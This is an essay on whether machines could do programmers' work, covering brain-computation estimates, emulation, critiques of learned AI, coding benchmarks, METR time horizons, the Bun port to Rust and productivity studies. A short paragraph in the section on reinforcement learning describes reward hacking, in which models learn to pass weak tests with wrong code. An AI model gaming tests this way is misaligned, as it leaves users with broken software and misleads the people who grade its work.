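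A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse down its output fibre. The fibre ends in many synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and there the pulse can release chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals a second) = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.

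The firing rate is the less certain number. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 firings a second. Carlsmith chose a lower rate mainly because firing uses energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, which makes neurons look more active than they are.

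The simplest model needs one operation per signal, which adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron. Eight-bit numbers would probably be precise enough, since experiments suggest that synapses have only a limited number of distinguishable strengths. In a real synapse, the effect of a signal rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one engineer budgets 40 operations just for that. A fuller model must also calculate whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change with learning. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations per signal for all of this, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

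The estimate assumes that a synapse needs no calculation while no signal is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update might take several operations. The estimate also assumes that what happens inside a cell matters only through the signals it sends. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted were sceptical of such simplifications. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take from 10^15 operations a second at the level of groups of neurons to 10^43 at the level of the random behaviour of single molecules.

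The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, a part of the nervous system that scientists understand fairly well. It takes signals from about a million light sensors and picks out edges, curves and movement. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) compared the retina with programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the visual cortex, and concluded that the computers of the day were 100,000 times too slow for human vision. He miscalculated 10,000 retinal operations a second as 3 million an hour, when it is 36 million. With the correct figure, the computers were more than a million times too slow.

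By 1988 Moravec had estimated the retina at 10^9 calculations a second and the whole brain at 10^14. The brain estimate is within Carlsmith's range, but the agreement is weak support. Carlsmith gives less weight to estimates extrapolated from the retina, because it may differ from the rest of the brain and some recent models of retinal cells need much more computing than Moravec allowed.

In 2020 a chip that did 10^14 operations a second cost about $10,000. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a more recent AI chip, does roughly 5 × 10^15 operations a second at eight-bit precision. One such chip exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, and about twenty would reach the top of his main range.

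Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would take about 350 to 3,500 of them, and they would have to exchange signals very quickly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that one such chip can do the calculations for a mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory. Large AI data centres hold many more than 3,500 chips. Unless human thought depends on much finer detail than the signals between cells, the hardware that premise 3 requires already exists.

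### Why a fast computer is not enough

By Moravec's figure, the $10,000 chip of 2020 matched a human brain in computing power, but nobody had a program that could make it do a programmer's job. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, though a better design might use fewer, but can't learn how to put them together.

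Finding the program can also take far more computing than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, needs about 10^10 operations to label one image, but training it took about 10^19. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training. A computer that can easily run a finished program may therefore be much too small to find it.

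The three main proposals for getting the program are to copy it from a brain, to search for it as evolution did, and to train a system on examples.

### Copying a brain

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which Chalmers's emulation argument relies on. Researchers would record the activity of a living brain, then cut the dead brain into extremely thin slices and map its wiring under a microscope. They would build a model from both sets of data and connect it to a robot or a simulated body. They could copy the brain this way without understanding how it thinks.

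Imitating a person's output is much easier than emulating the brain that produced it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

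The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is the obvious test. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the body but receive no signals back from it, and it cannot yet find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes basic sensing and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

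The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what each connection does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides. Recordings of living worms could supply some of the missing information, but the best ones capture only about half of the neurons at a time, and one large set of recordings took fewer than two readings a second.

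Researchers have also mapped the adult fruit fly's entire brain, and models based on the map have correctly predicted how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company's model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body.

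Neuroscientists objected strongly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined existing brain and body models, and that the system seemed to lack a model of the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the body. If engineers supply that link themselves, the virtual fly's walking does not show that the brain model can control walking. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed standards of success, which did not yet exist.

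Mapping a whole mammalian brain is much further off. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and about $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The biggest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people fully checked 104 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up more than two zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes).

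Better software could greatly lower the cost of mapping a brain, because the tissue is dead and can be processed at any pace. Recording activity in a living brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to find rules for predicting what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody knows how well that will work, or which molecules matter. Teams have run simulations on the scale of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and tested only whether the hardware could handle the load. Claude Shannon complained in 1961 that nobody had a complete description of the brain to copy, and that is still true.

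### Repeating evolution

One argument that such a machine can be built is that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it too. Moravec made an early argument of this kind. He pointed out that moderate intelligence had evolved several times. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours when the most complicated animals had only a primitive net of nerves, and crows, elephants and whales also developed their abilities separately. He concluded that intelligence develops naturally, without improbable leaps. He also compared the pace of technology with that of evolution, which led him to expect "truly smart machines by 2010".

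The argument from evolution has a selection problem, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Even if intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone asking how intelligence evolved would be living on a planet where it did. This would be true whether its evolution was nearly certain or very unlikely, so the mere fact that it happened here is weak evidence of how hard it was.

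Moravec's example of octopuses weakens this objection, because human existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming clever. But the example is evidence only about the steps that happened more than once. Octopuses and people inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so their separate evolution doesn't show that neurons were easy to evolve. The last steps to human intelligence also happened only once, since no octopus or crow has learned to do mathematics or write a program. People could ask how likely those steps were only if their own lineage had taken them, so the fact that it did isn't evidence that the steps were easy.

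Even if evolution was not lucky, repeating it could take too much computation. Suppose engineers repeated only the last ten million years, Moravec's figure for how long ago humans and other apes diverged, with a population of one million and 10^15 operations a second for each brain. Ten million years is about 3 × 10^14 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^35 operations. A million Blackwell Ultra chips would need around two million years to do them, not counting the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

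Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution so literally. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems, digestion and mating rather than intelligence, and evolution could not trace a failure to its cause, as Turing's experimenter could. The calculation therefore doesn't set a minimum for the effort needed to build intelligence. But any estimate of how much engineers could reduce that effort has to be based on their actual methods, not on the evolutionary record.

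### Learning from data

Developers build current AI systems, including language models, by training them on examples. Training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. It doesn't need a map of the brain, and it can draw on what people have worked out and written down.

Every learning system has built-in leanings, called inductive biases, that suit it to some problems better than others. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. No learning system does well on every conceivable problem, so success depends on how well its biases match the problems that people actually have.

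Training has automatically found many of the algorithms that Chalmers thought were missing in 2010. People now disagree about how capable this method can make machines, and some critics argue that it cannot bring them close to human ability.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, who first set out his objection to rules at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and years of practice among other people. A carpenter feels that a joint is too tight before she can say why. If someone tried to write her knowledge down as rules, each rule would need further rules about when to apply it, and those would need more rules in turn.

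Computers of the period fitted this description well. Programs did well where people could state the rules. Moravec reported in 1978 that MACSYMA, a program for algebra and calculus, was solving problems that its users would not otherwise have attempted, and that a chess program had just beaten an International Grandmaster in one serious game. He also wrote that computers were worst at what people find most natural, such as seeing, hearing and common sense.

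The part of the objection about hand-written rules does not apply to learned systems. If experts' tacit knowledge affects what they write or do, a system can learn some of it from many examples. Dreyfus still doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples as people do.

That doubt is reasonable, but it applies more to some jobs than others. A carpenter's feel for a joint leaves few traces in text, so a system trained on text will mostly miss it. A programmer's work is much better recorded. Code, error messages, bug reports and arguments about design are all text, and the computer shows whether a program runs. Programmers do have tacit knowledge, such as a sense that a design will cause trouble later, but bodily skill plays little part in it. Dreyfus's argument is therefore stronger against automating all of technology, much of which depends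 on bodily skill, than against automating software.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim. It accepts that human thought is a form of computation, but claims to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, and so impossible in practice. A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem is intractable, the resources needed to solve it soon become astronomical as its size grows.

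They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many perfect examples as she has time for from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

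B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains the ones that are human-like in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours were acceptable, guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The program only has to beat guessing by a small margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

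The proof links this task to another one already known to be hard. In that task, someone receives examples and has to tell whether a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

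Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could feed it the examples from Hirahara's task, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program did clearly better than chance, the perfect program must exist, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't. Ingenia's method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have one. They call the AI systems that people build "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail careful ones.

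Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof then needs Ingenia's method to work on Hirahara's examples, which have nothing to do with people. The method would therefore have to learn from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. The proof shows that no fast method can do this, which was already well known. It leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

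Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers learn easily. Nothing in the mathematics depends on human cognition, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "sorting pictures into bright and dark" and prove that learning to do this is intractable, although a computer can learn it very easily. Computers could also learn to label ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, once researchers used convolutional networks, whose inductive bias suits photographs. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure that a learning system can exploit. For instance, a record of people playing chess will contain mostly legal moves.

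The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour contains parts as hard to learn as scrambled code, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that people may use only a limited range of algorithms, and that learning may become much easier if the training data include the steps people take. He acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour could still turn out to be too hard to learn, but showing this would take evidence about human behaviour.

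His criticism looks decisive against the theorem as an argument about AI. Van Rooij and colleagues have a better case against people who call human-level AI inevitable, since nobody has proved that either. Even a repaired theorem would apply to machines that behave like people. Premise 3 requires only machines that do the same work, and a machine could prove theorems or design circuits very well without behaving like a mathematician or an engineer.

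### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also consider human-level AI mathematically impossible, but for a different reason. They argue that people and the processes that show intelligence are complex systems, and that no model we can make will capture their behaviour. Part of their case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if a long enough record of it is representative of what it will do in future. Rolling dice is ergodic, but the history of a friendship or a market isn't, because new kinds of event keep occurring. A system trained on the past isn't guaranteed to cope with them.

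This is a real difficulty for systems that learn from data, and they do fail when conditions change. But people face the same changing world with brains that also learned from a limited past, and they have no guarantee of success either. They get by with rough models and look again when something surprises them. A machine would need to do this only about as well as a person does, which takes much less than a complete model of the world or the brain. To rule that out, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why brains can do it and machines can't. Complexity alone isn't one, since a machine can be a complex system too.

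They also reject the argument that rising test scores prove AI is getting more intelligent. Scores can rise without any gain in ability because some systems were trained on the test questions, some tests contain mistakes, and developers tailor their work to the tests. The most useful evidence therefore comes from problems nobody had solved, or from puzzles unlike those in the training data.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

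FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. The best system scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about faulty tests has some basis here, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors in the old version can hardly explain a rise from about 5% to 97.6%.

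New theorems are a better test, if somebody checks them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, the same one behind its claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians need to check them before accepting them as theorems.

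ARC-AGI-3 tests how systems handle unfamiliar problems. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best system scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare systems. The difference suggests that much of the remaining failure on these puzzles comes from losing track of a long task, which people can follow without special software.

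## What programming requires and how well machines do it

Premise 4 is that machines can come to program as well as people do. But writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and machines are much better at some parts of the job than others.

Suppose a hospital wants software for booking appointments. The programmer first has to find out what the hospital wants, including things its staff never thought to mention, such as what should happen to a surgeon's patients when the surgeon is ill. Then she designs the software, deciding what its main parts will be and how they will exchange information. She writes the code and tests it on cases where she knows the right answer. If the hospital keeps using the software, somebody has to maintain it for years, fixing faults and adapting it as the hospital changes.

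Programmers usually work in teams, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how code gets from one programmer to the public. A developer records each small bundle of changes as a commit. When she finishes a piece of work, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review her changes and merge them into the shared code. The team periodically packages the code as a numbered release. Researchers use all three to measure programmers' output, and the results depend heavily on which one they count.

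### From program synthesis to coding agents

People tried to automate programming long before language models. In the 1970s Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger worked on deductive synthesis, in which a person states in logic what a program must do, and the machine searches for a proof that every input has a suitable output, then extracts a program from the proof. The program is certain to match the description, but an exact description can be as hard to write as the program itself, and the search for a proof soon becomes infeasible as programs get longer. Another approach starts from examples. In 2013 Microsoft added a feature to Excel that uses one or two cells a user has rewritten to generate a small program that does the rest. It works because it searches only programs in a tiny language for editing text.

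Language models learned to program from the enormous amount of code that people had published. In 2021 OpenAI tested a model called Codex on 164 short exercises with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Often at least one of the hundred programs was correct, but the model could not identify which.

Demirer and colleagues divide the tools that followed into three generations. Autocomplete tools, which spread from 2022, suggest the next lines as a developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and asynchronous agents work on a task alone. *Agentic Much?*, a 2026 study of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, dates the rapid spread of agents to the first half of 2025 and notes that they can produce a whole pull request from a description of the task.

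### How a coding agent works

A coding agent has two parts, a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools for actions such as searching files, editing them and running commands. The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request, which the scaffold carries out. The scaffold then adds the result to the text so far and gives all of it back to the model, which writes its next request.

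To fix a fault in the hospital's software, the agent might search for the code that cancels appointments, read it, change a line and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the model can use it to try something else. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or text. The model's only record of what it has done is this text and any notes it has saved in files. The model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the record of a long job, and important details can get lost.

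The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how much it has achieved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also make a task that needs twenty operations take eighty.

Code suits training by trial and error unusually well. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. A computer can grade a program by running its tests in seconds, and can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the code. Legal arguments take longer to grade, since a lawyer might need an hour to judge one and years might pass before a court showed whether she was right.

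Tests check only some cases. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests try it on 2 and 5 and then on 1 and 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both. Training based on these tests would reward it as highly as a correct function, and models learn to exploit such gaps, which researchers call reward hacking. Tests also don't measure whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code or whether its intended users wanted it.

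### What no programmer can do

Some mathematical results limit what programs can find out about other programs, and people sometimes take them as proof that machines can't replace programmers. The best known is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose a program H could tell whether any program would stop on a given input. Another program, D, could then take the text of any program p and run H to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it won't. H is wrong in this case, so no such H can exist.

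In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what programs compute rather than how their code looks. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Sorting lists correctly is one such property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program does this. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, one could write a program q that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then sorts whatever list the user supplied. q sorts correctly exactly when p stops on x, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step. The checker's answer about q would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

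People have no general method for these questions either. If they had one made up of rules that a clerk could follow, a Turing machine could follow it too. People also don't seem able to answer the questions by insight. For example, one program starts with any whole number above zero, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. A beginner can write it in a few lines, but no mathematician has proved that it stops for every starting number.

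Programmers rarely need a general method, because they don't have to judge every possible program. They write one program and have a reason why it should work. For example, a loop must end because the list it processes gets shorter on every pass. A machine can do the same. Programmers also use checkers that err on the safe side. Rust's compiler, the program that translates Rust code into a form the computer can run, rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code is free of certain memory errors. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker must also reject some harmless code, so Rust lets programmers mark passages as "unsafe" and take responsibility for them.

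### Time horizons

Since the theorems apply equally to people and machines, how well machines can program has to be measured. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

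Professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at each task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The decline is usually gradual. If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, its chance of success on an eight-hour task is still about 23% on this curve.

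GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 207 days over the whole period. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and, according to METR (2026), increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the larger set, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and began warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

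Horizon estimates for the most capable systems are unreliable because the curve can locate the 50% point accurately only if there are enough tasks on both sides of it. Once a system succeeds at most of the long tasks, a few results can move its horizon by many hours. The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of the tasks had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's value instead. They also estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

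An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a programmer's day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people who did them had never seen the code. When METR set some tasks from its own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between one and three hours' work for someone who knew the code. This is a rough figure from a small sample, but it suggests that the horizon depends heavily on whose time is used to measure it.

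METR published a new version of the measure in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new version includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgment than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents' horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter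 than METR's chart suggests.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses real faults and requests reported in open-source projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and passes if its changes satisfy the tests that came with the original programmers' solution. Developers have mostly used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people checked.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified looked very fast. Kwa and colleagues calculated that time horizons on it were doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's estimates of how long the problems take humans were too low for the easier ones.

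More serious faults came to light in February 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so their scores could be too high as well as too low.

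Passing the tests is also a lower standard than people apply at work. According to a short news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench, because the code was poor or ignored a project's conventions. A rejected change may still be useful, since a reviewer can usually ask for corrections, but somebody has to read it and say what is wrong.

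### The port of Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, while one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, supervised. He describes the work in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product, and he used a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

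He wanted to change languages because Bun kept crashing or wasting memory. In Zig, the programmer has to make sure the program gives back each piece of memory exactly once, which is easy to get wrong. Rust does much of this automatically, and its compiler catches many of the remaining mistakes.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. The first full attempt went wrong within minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code were undoing each other's work. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible, and split the agents into four groups of 16. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume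 the code was wrong.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and left around 1,600 compiler errors, which agents fixed in about 12 hours. They spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

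Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, but Rust leaves the equivalent code out of the finished product. One assertion in Bun also did some necessary work, so that work stopped happening in the released version. The team has fixed all 19 faults, and Sumner counts 128 older ones that the new version corrects. The new version is already in use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

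Translating a program is close to an ideal job for agents. The old program defined what the new one had to do, and Bun already had tests that made over a million checks. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Sumner himself made the two largest decisions, to translate everything at once and to keep the original structure. The port is very good evidence that agents can write and test code on a large scale, but they had little chance to find out what anyone wanted or to design anything new.

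### Brooks on the hard part

In his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks explained why this distinction matters. He divided the difficulty of software into accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools, such as an awkward language or a slow computer, and essential difficulty, which comes from what the software has to do. The hospital's rules about referrals, emergencies and staff holidays are complicated in any programming language, have to fit other systems that the programmer doesn't control, and keep changing. Brooks thought that deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part.

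Fred Brooks predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He distinguished the difficulty inherent in software from "accidental" difficulty, which comes from the tools and methods used to write it. If accidental difficulty takes up less than nine-tenths of the work, removing all of it cannot make programmers ten times as productive, and Brooks believed that earlier improvements had already removed most of it.

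The port of Bun is a striking example of machines overcoming what Brooks called accidental difficulty, since it changed the program's language but not its purpose. But agents also do some of the work he called essential. An agent that makes a program run 30 times faster has to choose an approach, and an agent given a one-paragraph description has to decide much of the design. Brooks's prediction was about tools that help with the accidental part, and he did not prove that a machine could never do the essential part.

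His doubts remain strongest about finding out what people want. An agent can ask the hospital's staff questions, but it can't test whether it asked the right ones. Kwa and colleagues found a related weakness in records of failed runs by models from 2023 and 2024. Agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

### Naur on understanding a program

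In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the real result of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are by-products. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is built as it is, and can change the program without spoiling it.

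Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the full code, good documentation and personal advice from the first group, but repeatedly proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the design and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once. Years later, when the first group was no longer involved, other programmers' additions had made the original structure useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who have its theory leave, and that nobody can fully recover the theory from the text.

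An agent starts most jobs like Naur's second group, with only the text. The evidence that agents perform like outside contractors rather than maintainers fits his view well. But an agent can read far more code and documentation in an hour than a new employee can, and a written guide was enough for dozens of agents to translate Bun consistently. The port doesn't refute Naur, because the man supervising it had written the original and could notice when something was going wrong. A better test would be for agents to maintain a large program for several years without help from anyone who had worked on it.

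If Naur is right, engineers who only approve the code that agents write may never form a theory of the program. Scientific American reports research by Anthropic suggesting that junior developers who rely too heavily on AI may find it harder to understand the code they have produced with it. A company whose engineers don't understand its code would depend on agents to maintain that code as well as to write new code.

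### Whether programmers get more done

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason not to rely on people's own impressions, but the trial covered only the tools of early 2025 and programmers who already had what Naur would call the theory of their projects.

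METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but that the method no longer works. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also ran several agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

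*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, and placed no limit on their use of AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

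AI caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, while allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, but they can't confirm this because developers chose when to start. The new pull requests were larger than before and included more features and fixes, so they weren't trivial.

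The gain was 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. Naur would have expected this difference, since old code depends more on things that only its maintainers know. But the newer code also used more modern languages, which may be part of the reason.

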